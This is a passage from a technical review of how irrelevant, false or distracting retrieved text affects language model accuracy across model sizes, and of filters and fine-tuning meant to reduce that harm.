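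The same instruction accounts for much of the six-point gap between no text and retrieved text. Eight questions went from right to wrong or unanswered when the model got retrieved passages, and the search had failed on all eight. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model said the San Francisco 49ers without passages and "Not enough information" with them. The gap is only nine runs out of 147, many of them repeats of the same question, so its exact size means little.

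If a filter deletes the off-topic passages but the instruction stays in the prompt, the model presumably still outputs "Not enough information", now because there is no text at all. To recover the 83.7%, the system must also let the model use its own knowledge. A trial that deletes the passages and lifts this restriction at the same time can't show how much of the improvement came from the deletion.

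Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such an instruction on its own, by running the same questions with and without it. It told the models to answer only from text that applies to the question, and to decline if there was none or if the texts conflicted. With only a misplaced fact in the prompt, the results changed as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 56.8% | 31.0% | 12.2% |
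| Only from applicable text | 7.0% | 15.2% | 77.9% |

The instruction halved wrong answers but lowered accuracy by almost 50 points. By the rule *L* > *x*/*y*, it improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.1 points. That threshold would be lower in practice, because the experiment used only questions the models could already answer, and the instruction would reduce accuracy less on other questions. But even with only the right text in the prompt, it lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

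### Inside the model

None of this explains why a plainly irrelevant sentence lowers the chance of the right answer at all. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside models with about 7 billion parameters. A language model gives every possible next token a score, the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. They divide added text into five types and measure how each one changes the logit of the right answer. For a prompt that ends in "The capital of Germany is", the results were:

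| Type | Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the logit for "Berlin" falls by 2.3, the word becomes ten times less likely relative to any word whose logit stays the same. In this example, a sentence about computers did almost as much harm as a false statement about the capital, while a sentence about France helped.

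The model's internal representation of the word "Germany" still held the information about the country, so the harm did not come from losing it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues traced part of the harm to attention heads. Each layer splits its attention among many heads, and each head takes information from the text and adds it to the position where the model is about to write the answer. They looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer than they did without it, and called these intrusion heads.

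Most of the drop in the logit of "Berlin" occurs because these heads contribute less from the rest of the prompt, including the question. Attention is limited, so attending to the irrelevant sentence leaves less attention for the question. The heads also copy "computers" to the answer position, but this has almost no direct effect on the logit of "Berlin".

This suggests a repair, which Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues tested by blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text. The blocked heads then attend to the question again. The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual prompts, and used the same ones for all four tasks. They left out heads that the model needs for reading useful passages. Across the tasks, this recovered 56.9% of the accuracy lost to distractors, ranging from 48.5% on HotpotQA to 63.3% on a set of medical questions. Blocking twenty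 heads, including some that also read useful text, recovered only 30.5%.

They also replaced the model's whole internal state at the answer position, in one layer, with the state from a run without the distractors. That recovered 97.6%, so nearly all of the damage passes through that state. This isn't a practical fix, because a system that had the prompt without the distractors would use that prompt instead.

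Blocking heads resembles pruning, but the text stays in the prompt and the other heads can still attend to it. The method works without a filter to identify irrelevant passages, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. About 43% of the loss also remains. The experiments used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

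Whether a model has been trained to follow instructions makes a large difference. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put true statements such as "Paris is part of France" in front of questions such as which country Tokyo is in. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the version trained to follow instructions. Nearly all retrieval systems use instruction-trained models, so losses measured in base models probably overstate the losses in these systems.

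### Are larger models more distractible?

Any word in a language model's prompt becomes more likely to appear in its answer, whether or not the word is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. Two 2026 studies measured how the effect changes with model size and reached partly opposite conclusions.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested two older families of base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put a word into the prompt and measured how much this raised the word's logit as the next word of the answer. They fitted the increase to a power law, *aN*^*b*, where *N* is the number of parameters. The increase shrank with model size for false statements (*b* = −0.33) but grew for random words (*b* = +0.22) and, more slowly, for irrelevant sentences (*b* = +0.09). The small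 growth for irrelevant sentences could be only a change of scale, because logits are not on the same scale in every model. Without any added text, the logit of the right answer also grew with model size, with an exponent of about 0.13.

Liu and Chu measured whole sentences instead of single words, in 20 newer models from four families. Larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, unless it was false, in which case they were slightly more likely to repeat it. The added sentence also had a larger effect in big models on the probability of sentences on similar topics that were not in the prompt. Liu and Chu interpret this to mean that small models copy the words, while large ones pick up the subject and style.

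Neither measure shows whether the answer is right, because a word's logit can double and still be far too low for the model to choose that word. Other experiments score finished answers, and their results also disagree. The last row of the table below comes from *The Curse of Helpfulness*, by Su, Xu and colleagues (2026). They hid stray notes such as "Output as JSON" in documents that the model was supposed to translate or edit. A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all three notes in the document.

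| Experiment | Added text | Measure | Small → large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiraz and colleagues | Hard distractor beside the right passage | Accuracy lost | 11.1 → 5.9 points (Llama, 3B to 70B) |
| Kukreja, Sah and colleagues | False statement | Rise in the false word's logit | 9.69 → 2.30 (111M to 13B) |
| Kukreja, Sah and colleagues | Random word | Rise in that word's logit | 0.82 → 1.97 (111M to 13B) |
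| Liu and Chu | Statement of opinion | Rise in log-probability of repeating it, per token | 3.91 → 3.35 (Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B) |
| Wang and colleagues | False statement beside the right text | Known answers lost to the false one | 14.7% → 27.5% (Qwen3, 8B to 32B) |
| Su and colleagues | Stray instructions | Tasks passed | 66.0% → 37.6% (Qwen3, 0.6B to 235B) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of text added. Stray instructions are a special case because a model that is better at detecting and following instructions will also detect the wrong ones. Su and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helped the three Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include the largest model, but made the smaller standard models worse.

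The results of Amiraz and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are harder to reconcile, since both concern factual questions with the right passage in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues used distractors that a good reader can see do not answer the question, whereas Wang and colleagues used false statements that do answer it, with nothing in the text to show which of the two statements is false. The larger models were also tested on a different set of questions, because each model got only those it had answered correctly closed-book, 387 for the smallest Qwen3 and 512 for the largest. The largest model may have learned the answers to the additional questions less firmly.

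Amiraz and colleagues' experiment most closely matches ordinary search results, and in it the small models were clearly more distractible than the large ones. False statements are a separate problem that a relevance filter would not solve.

All of these results come from models released before 2026. Su and colleagues tested the newest ones, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and others from late 2025, which did better than most but still followed some of the stray notes. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), irrelevant text made GPT-5 lose about half of the answers it had got right without retrieved text in one group of questions about when companies were founded, though with a margin of error of 17 points. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help write and check their questions but not to answer them, and they suggest testing larger commercial models and models that reason before answering next.

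### From planted text to search results

When experimenters add irrelevant or misleading text themselves, they know exactly what is in the prompt, so they can identify what caused a wrong answer. They can rarely do this with real search results. But most of these experiments also guarantee that the prompt contains the right passage, which a real filter may delete.

Llama 3.2 3B scored 71.5% with the right passage and a hard distractor, and 82.6% with the right passage alone. If it can answer 20% of the questions closed-book, a filter that always removes the distractor but loses the right passage with probability *p* gives an accuracy of 82.6 − 62.6*p*, which beats 71.5 only if *p* is below 18%. For Llama 3.3 70B, assuming a closed-book accuracy of 40%, the limit on *p* is 14%. The small model loses more when the right passage is removed but also gains more when the distractor is, so with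 these guessed closed-book accuracies the two limits are similar. If the small model could answer none of the questions closed-book, its limit would still be 13%.

Real search results also contain several distractors at once, which may support each other. Five web pages that repeat the same outdated figure could well do more harm than one, but a test with a single planted passage can't show this. Planted texts also tend to be short and clear. Wang and colleagues' misplaced facts state their year or place in a single sentence, whereas a real web page may give the date once at the top, or not at all. The researchers therefore think their results may understate the problem. *MUDDLE* (2026) is somewhat more realistic because it plants whole documents, and it separates those on the same topic from random ones.

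It is less clear that artificial distractors are worse than real ones. Amiraz and colleagues looked for passages more distracting than the top reranked search result, either by generating them or by searching in another way, and succeeded for about 48% of questions. For the rest, the top result was at least as distracting as anything they generated or found.

The experimenters label a passage irrelevant if it doesn't contain the answer, but such a passage may still be useful. Niu, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top guesses were "love" and "football". When they put a sentence before it saying that the main language of Russia is Russian, the top guesses included "Spanish". The model would be less likely to misunderstand a direct question, but a filter that keeps only passages with the answer would have deleted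 the sentence about Russia.

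## Controlled experiments: what models of different sizes do with retrieved text

Large models can answer more questions correctly without retrieved text, so wrongly deleting a passage harms their answers less often. It is much less clear how well small models turn retrieved text into correct answers, and experiments on the same small models have given opposite results.

### Rare and popular facts

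Mallen, Asai and colleagues ran an early test in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from a database of facts, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each question's subject is. They then tested ten older models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, with and without one retrieved paragraph.

On the 4,000 questions about the most obscure subjects, size made little difference when models answered without retrieved text. A 6-billion-parameter model got 15% right, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 19%. With a retrieved paragraph, a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 answering without one.

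Across all of PopQA, the retrieved paragraph changed GPT-3's answer from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%. Deleting all the paragraphs would therefore lower GPT-3's accuracy by seven points. But the paragraph contained the reference answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and in only 14% of those where it did harm. A filter that deleted every paragraph lacking the answer would prevent 86% of the harm (8.6 points) and lose 12% of the help (2 points), for a net gain of about 6.6 points. No real filter can do this, because it would have to know the answer, but the figure gives an idea of what a good one might achieve.

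Mallen and colleagues tested a simpler method called Adaptive Retrieval. The system skips retrieval when the subject of a question is popular enough that the model probably knows the answer, with a separate popularity threshold for each type of fact. The best version, which also used passages that GPT-3 wrote itself, raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less. When the researchers tuned the thresholds for these models, the system retrieved text for nearly every question, because the models rarely did better without it.

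### A study in which retrieval made small models worse

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, by Sanchit Pandey, provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. Pandey tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Each model first answered closed-book, and Pandey used the results to separate the questions that model knew from those it didn't. Four of the models then answered again with passages from a dense retriever, and again with an oracle passage at the top of the list. The main results cover only the 756 questions for which Pandey could find an oracle passage.

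The table shows exact match in percent for the three Qwen 2.5 models. The net effects are in points.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known closed-book | 9.0 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Unknown questions, with search results | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown questions, with an oracle passage | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known questions, with search results | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known questions, with an oracle passage | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
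| Net effect of search results | −1.6 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| Net effect of an oracle passage | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

The net effect is *g* − *h* from the break-even rule, written in terms of known and unknown questions:

net effect = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

With search results, the 7-billion-parameter model gains 8.0 points on unknown questions and loses 100 − 48.8 = 51.2 points on known ones. The net effect is 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5, or about −3 points. By the break-even rule, deleting all the text helps once the model knows more than 8.0/(8.0 + 51.2) = 13.5% of the answers, and this model knew 18.5%. Based on the paper's confidence intervals, each net effect has a margin of error of roughly two points, so only the 7B result is clearly negative.

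The smallest model, with 360 million parameters, got almost nothing right whether or not it was given text. Pandey tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 questions from Natural Questions, without the oracle condition. Its score fell from 24.0% closed-book to 17.5% with search results.

If these results hold in general, even a filter that deleted all the retrieved text would slightly help a small model. Pandey concludes that better retrieval alone would not help models of this size much.

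### Problems with the oracle passages

The same models have done far better in another study. With an oracle passage, Pandey's 3B and 7B models answered about 18% and 23% of all questions correctly. In experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 models of the same two sizes scored 80.9% and 82.4% on Natural Questions with the right passage in the prompt. Differences in scoring could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. When Pandey also counted wordy and partly matching answers as correct, the 7B model's score on unknown questions rose only from 14.6% to about 21%.

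A likelier cause is the choice of oracle passages. Pandey picked passages that contain the reference answer as a string, but such passages don't always support the answer. For example, a football report that mentions Denmark would qualify for the question of which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. The collection held 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. Pandey sampled it by article, so the article a question was based on had only about a 2% chance of being included. Yet 75.6% of the questions had a matching passage. Other articles can state the same fact, but many of the matching passages presumably just mention the answer in passing. HotpotQA questions also tend to need two passages, and the oracle supplied only one.

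Pandey checked for this by leaving out the 15% of oracle passages with the lowest scores, and accuracy changed by no more than a point. This check would be enough if only a few passages were bad, but not if most were.

Some of the recorded failures may have been reasonable responses to a poor passage. In 24% of its failures with an oracle passage, the 7B model declined to answer. The 3B model, asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, replied that it could not determine this from the provided context. The prompt had told it to answer from the context, so the reply was correct if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber only in some other connection. The most common failure, though, was an answer with no real overlap with the passage, which made up 61% of the 7B model's failures and 73% of the 3B model's. For example, the 3B model called the Jutland Peninsula "a large body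 of water". A poor passage may explain why the model got no help, but it doesn't explain this error.

Pandey also tested whether the instruction caused the drop in accuracy. On 200 questions, the 3B model got 19.5% right closed-book, 12.0% when told to answer from the search results, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped. Telling the model it could ignore the results made almost no difference, at least for this model.

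The known and unknown labels exaggerate both effects. A model scores 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones by definition, so any change to the prompt can only lower the first figure and raise the second. Some answers would have changed from right to wrong even if the added text had been blank. Exact match adds to the apparent losses because it marks a right answer wrong when the model puts it in a longer sentence, which is more likely when the model has a context to refer to. The net effect is the difference in overall accuracy, so the labels don't distort it, but exact match still does.

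Pandey quantized four of the five models, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This probably matters less. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that 4-bit quantization did not impair models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on retrieval tasks they already did well. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found losses of up to 16% in finding information, but in very long prompts. Pandey's Llama 3.1 8B, which was not quantized, also did worse with search results.

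### The same models with all of Wikipedia

The size of the collection seems to matter a lot. In Pandey's study, the top five search results contained the answer for only 24.5% of the questions. The right article was usually missing, so most search results could only distract the model. (The paper's overall figure of 16.3% includes a third dataset for which the search never found an answer.)

*Search-R1* (2025) is mainly about training models to run their own searches, but it includes plain retrieval as a comparison. It used Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, a retriever from the same family as Pandey's, the top three passages and exact match, but searched a full copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The results in percent, closed-book and then with retrieved text, were:

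| Dataset | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.6 → 34.8 | 13.4 → 34.9 |
| TriviaQA | 28.8 → 54.4 | 40.8 → 58.5 |
| PopQA | 10.8 → 38.7 | 14.0 → 39.2 |
| HotpotQA | 14.9 → 25.5 | 18.3 → 29.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 24.4 → 22.6 | 25.0 → 23.5 |
| Average of all seven datasets | 13.4 → 27.0 | 18.1 → 30.4 |

The closed-book scores are close to Pandey's, but here retrieval helped a lot. On Natural Questions it more than tripled the 3B model's score and brought it level with the 7B model. Deleting all the retrieved text would lower the smaller model's score by 13.6 points on average and the larger model's by 12.3. Retrieval also helped an 8-billion-parameter model in the trials of Zero-RAG, a method for removing text that the model already knows. Pandey's finding that retrieval did net harm therefore seems to apply to small models with very poor search, not to small models in general.

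A wider range of sizes appears in the work of Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*. They gave five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the best eight chunks of text from a collection of web pages, and varied the collection from 22 million to 264 million pages. They were interested in what a larger collection adds, but the same figures also give the cost of deleting eleven-twelfths of the collection more or less at random. In exact match:

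| Model | Natural Questions | Loss | TriviaQA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25.1 → 16.7 | 8.4 | 49.1 → 37.2 | 11.9 |
| 1.7B | 31.3 → 23.7 | 7.6 | 61.2 → 49.8 | 11.4 |
| 4B | 34.9 → 28.5 | 6.4 | 70.8 → 59.8 | 11.0 |
| 8B | 35.8 → 30.2 | 5.5 | 73.3 → 62.9 | 10.4 |
| 14B | 37.7 → 32.5 | 5.2 | 75.3 → 66.6 | 8.7 |

On both datasets, the smaller the model, the more it lost. This fairly directly supports the suspicion that removal hurts small models most, though the differences on TriviaQA are small. The removal was unusual, however, because the models still got eight chunks each time, so when the cut deleted a good chunk, a worse one replaced it. The loss therefore combines the effects of missing answers and additional distractors, while a filter that deletes text from the prompt would cause only the missing answers.

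Ning and colleagues separated known from unknown questions in the same way as Pandey. When the models went from having no text to retrieving it from the smallest collection, they got 16% to 21% of their unknown questions right, and the large models had no clear advantage. To measure how well each model used the text, Ning and colleagues divided this percentage by the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained the answer. The ratio peaked near 42% for the 1.7B and 4B models and was lower for the 14B model.

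That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the large model. The rescue rate covers only the questions a model can't answer on its own, while the other share covers all questions. The questions a 14B model can't answer are probably more obscure than those a 1.7B model can't, so the search will find their answers less often, which makes the large model's ratio look worse. Still, these results don't suggest that a model with a few billion parameters is unable to use what it retrieves.

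### Text that is sufficient to answer

String matching is a rough way to tell whether a text can answer a question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a better one. It calls a text sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible answer from the information in it, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

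To apply this at scale, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each question's text was sufficient to answer it, without showing it the reference answer. On 115 difficult examples that people had labeled, Gemini was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the answer string. When the string was present, the text was still insufficient in 13% of cases, and that figure would surely be higher in a collection like Pandey's.

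The researchers used the human labels to compare how five models fail. The figures are percentages of the 63 questions with sufficient text and of the 52 without it.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Wrong | Declined | Insufficient: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
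| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |

Gemma, the smallest model with a published size, answered a quarter of the questions wrongly even when the text was sufficient. The three strongest models rarely did that, but when the text was insufficient, two of them answered wrongly more than a third of the time, which is no better than Gemma. With so few questions, differences of about ten percentage points may be due to chance.

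The gap was much larger on two of the three bigger benchmarks, where Gemini supplied the labels. With sufficient text, Gemma got 23.3% right on MuSiQue and 27.5% on FreshQA, a set of questions about recent events, while GPT-4o got 83.4% and 89.1%. On HotpotQA the two were close, at 64.1% and 71.9%. Joren and colleagues attribute this to the shorter texts in the HotpotQA test, which had five retrieved passages, compared with up to 6,000 tokens in the others. If they are right, Gemma had more trouble finding the answer in a long text than using it, and pruning would make the answer easier to find.

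They also tested Mistral 7B, which is closer in size to Pandey's models. Retrieved text raised its accuracy from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue and from 32.0% to 46.6% on HotpotQA. Removing the text raised its hallucination rate from 59.4% to 63.6% on MuSiQue and from 44.2% to 60.4% on HotpotQA. Removing all retrieved text would therefore have been a bad choice for this model, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. In the CRAG results, by contrast, removing the web pages lowered every model's hallucination rate. Mistral seldom declined to answer HotpotQA questions with or without the text, so without it the model mostly guessed.

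Deleting insufficient text may not be safe, because models got a surprising number of questions right with it. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o answered 59.5% of such questions correctly and Gemma 37.9%. Much of this is prior knowledge or guessing at yes-or-no questions, but Joren and colleagues found that some right answers remained after they set aside the questions a model could answer closed-book. One example question is which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role itself. A filter that requires sufficient text would delete that list. Large models probably lose more from such a filter than small ones, because they are more likely to know the missing information.

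### Models trained from scratch

Ready-made models of different sizes may also differ in training data and methods, so comparing them leaves some doubt about the effect of size. To avoid this problem, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They set aside other text from the same source for retrieval. Each model answered questions from nine benchmarks with and without five retrieved passages.

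Their main measure is the perplexity of the right answer, which is roughly one divided by the average probability that the model gives to each character of it. Lower is better. They fitted the improvement from retrieval to a formula:

gain = *C* × *N*^−*δ* × (*D*/*N*)^−*ζ* × log(1 + *ηR*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the searchable collection. The other letters are constants fitted to each benchmark. If *δ* is positive, the gain shrinks as models grow, and if *ζ* is positive, it shrinks as they are trained on more tokens per parameter. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, *δ* was 0.60, so a model with 100 times as many parameters gets about a sixteenth of the gain, if *D*/*N* and *R* stay the same.

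Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the error rate on each of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and both exponents were always negative. By this measure, larger and better-trained models gained more from retrieval.

The two results are compatible because a model answers correctly only if the right option is more probable than the others. In an invented example with two options, the text raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 4% and for the wrong one from 2% to 6%. The right answer is now four times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. For a large model, the text raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 24%, while the wrong one stays at 22%. This is a much smaller relative increase, but the model now chooses the right answer. The researchers found that the reversal already appeared when they compared the options' probabilities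 with each other, before counting right and wrong choices.

Perplexity also favours small models because theirs starts much higher and has more room to fall. The accuracy results are more relevant to whether pruning leads to wrong answers, but they come only from multiple-choice tests. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the model has to write the answer, accuracy barely changed across the models, so there was no trend to fit. The conditions were also hard on small models, since five passages of 900 tokens exceed the 4,096 tokens these models can read.

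In another test, the models retrieved passages from their own training data instead of new text. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity 72% to 92% as much as retrieving new text did. Models evidently retain only part of their training text, so a filter should not delete a passage merely because it was in the training data. It would need to check whether the model can answer the question without the passage. The test measured perplexity, so its result may not carry over fully to accuracy.

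### Needing text more and using it less well

A small model can need retrieved text more than a large one but use it less well. In the notation of the break-even rule, helpful passages add (1 − *k*)*a* to a model's accuracy. A small model knows fewer answers, so its 1 − *k* is larger, but its *a* is often smaller because passages help it with a smaller share of the questions it can't answer alone.

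Suppose a small model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly without retrieved text, and a large model answers 60. Retrieved passages let the small model answer a quarter of its remaining questions correctly, and the large model half of its remaining questions. Each model gains 20 correct answers, so a filter that deletes all the helpful passages removes half of the small model's 40 correct answers but only a quarter of the large model's 80.

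The experiments disagree mainly about how quickly *a* falls as models get smaller. In Pandey's data, *a* with an oracle passage was 10.0% at 1.5 billion parameters and 14.6% at 7 billion, a difference that outweighed the small model's greater need. Ning and colleagues found almost no decline down to 0.6 billion, so the smallest model lost the most. Their passages came from a much better search, which makes their result more relevant to a working system. The accuracy of Yu and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model also fell with pruning, which fits Ning and colleagues' result.

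A model's family can matter as much as its size. *RARE* (2025), a benchmark of how well models handle flawed retrieval, found that larger models were generally more robust, but Qwen3-8B did better than Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B. A rule such as "don't prune for models under 7 billion parameters" would therefore be unreliable. It is safer to measure *k*, *a* and *b* (the share of known answers that passages make wrong) for each model, which takes one run with the retrieved text and one without.

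Whether filtering hurts a small model also depends on what kind of text the filter deletes. Dropping a whole source because the model probably knows the answer suits large models, as Adaptive Retrieval showed, but rarely small ones. The experiments with distractors and filler suggested that small models should benefit most from shortening a long prompt while keeping the answer. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) tested small models on questions about research papers. It found that they could approach the performance of larger models with good retrieval, but that longer and noisier text hurt them disproportionately.

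## Trials of filters that judge relevance

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew which passages held the answer, but a filter in real use has to estimate this. The most common kind scores each piece of text for relevance to the question and drops the low-scoring pieces. It does not test whether the text helps the answering model, so one filter can serve many models, including commercial ones whose internals are not public.

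### Dropping passages that do not support the answer

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, built a filter from an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Llama 2 13B answers each question twice, once without retrieved text and once with a retrieved passage. The entailment model then estimates the probability that the passage implies the second answer. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps the second answer; otherwise it discards the passage and uses the first. For multi-step questions, the answering model writes out sub-questions and searches for each one, and every intermediate answer has to pass the same check.

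In one example, the question is who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Without retrieved text, Llama correctly answered Steve Burton. The search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for a different role, and with that passage in the prompt Llama answered incorrectly. The passage doesn't say who plays Jason, so the filter should reject it, and Llama should then answer correctly again.

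The table shows scores with the top Google result and with a passage retrieved for some other question. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, and Fermi has questions that need rough estimates. 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle have ordinary multi-step questions.

| Dataset | Closed-book | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
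|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

With random passages, the filter brought the score back almost exactly to the closed-book level. It also undid the harm that real search results did on StrategyQA and Fermi. But where retrieval helped, the filter removed much of the benefit. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the top result added 21.1 points, and filtering removed 14.1 of those points.

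To find out why, Yoran and colleagues read cases in which the entailment score was low but the passage had led the language model to the right answer. In about half of them, the passage did imply the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the passage didn't imply the answer, and the language model had probably supplied the missing part from its own knowledge, as in the *Claudine's Return* example.

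Some of the harm that the filter prevented came from the few worked examples in the prompt. When each example came with a top search result, a random passage cut accuracy on Natural Questions from 29.6% to 17.2%. When the examples had no passages, accuracy fell only to 28.2%. The examples with passages apparently made the model more likely to rely on whatever text it was given.

The filter's effect also depended on the size of the answering model. On Natural Questions with the top search result, the filter lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by 2.6 to 4.2 points under all four prompts. It raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B by 0.4 to 1.2 points. When the filter rejects a passage, the model answers without it, and the larger model answered 38.4% of questions correctly without retrieved text, compared with 29.6% for the smaller one. This is fairly direct evidence that a filter can lower a smaller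 model's accuracy without lowering a larger one's. The larger model's gains amount to two to six questions out of 500, however, and may well be chance.

### Training the answering model instead

Yoran and colleagues also tried leaving the bad passages in and training the model to answer correctly despite them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B separately for three datasets, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 500 from each of the other two. At each step, the model received a top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. Each model took no more than 3.5 hours to train on one graphics processor.

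| Model | Natural Questions: top result | Random | 2WikiMultiHopQA: top result | Random | StrategyQA: top result | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained, no filter | 40.6 | 22.0 | 53.1 | 17.5 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| Not trained, with filter | 37.0 | 29.4 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained without passages | 42.8 | 31.1 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
| Trained on top results | 46.3 | 31.4 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
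| Trained on the mixture | 45.7 | 33.8 | 66.9 | 41.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Training on the mixture beat the filter in every test, including by 27.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the top result. Much of that gain came from practice at the task, since the model trained without passages also did far better than the untrained one. The irrelevant passages in the training data helped mainly when the search failed. Compared with training on top results alone, they added an average of 0.2 points when the prompt contained a top result and 3.2 points when it contained a random passage. On Natural Questions with the top result, the trained 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7%, compared with 42.4% for the best untrained version of Llama 2 70B.

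A comparison in *FltLM* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also favours training. *FltLM* tested a 6-billion-parameter model on three multi-step datasets, with and without a retriever that passed on only the most relevant documents. Before fine-tuning, this selection raised the average F1 from 47.1 to 50.2. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score was 65.2 without selection and 65.3 with it, so selection made almost no difference to the trained model.

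Training's main advantage over a filter is that it cannot delete a needed passage. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the prompt stays as long and expensive as before. It may also transfer poorly. When Yoran and colleagues trained on two of their datasets and tested on two others, the model trained on the mixture scored 64.7 on Bamboogle when given the top result, below an untrained model's 68.9 with its best prompt. On Fermi, it scored 29.2, slightly below the 31.3 of a model trained without passages. Both test sets are small, so these gaps are uncertain.

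### FILCO: choosing one sentence

An entailment filter that accepts a passage keeps all of it, including any misleading sentences around the answer. FILCO, which Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, was an early attempt to filter by sentence. It trains a language model to read the question and the passages and write out only the useful text. To make the training data, the researchers picked the best sentence for each question in one of three ways:

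- **String inclusion** takes the first sentence that contains the right answer.
- **Word overlap** takes the sentence with the highest token F1 against the right answer or, for fact-checking, against the claim. The F1 has to be above 0.5.
- **Probability gain** takes the sentence that most increases the answering model's probability of giving the right answer, relative to its probability without the sentence.

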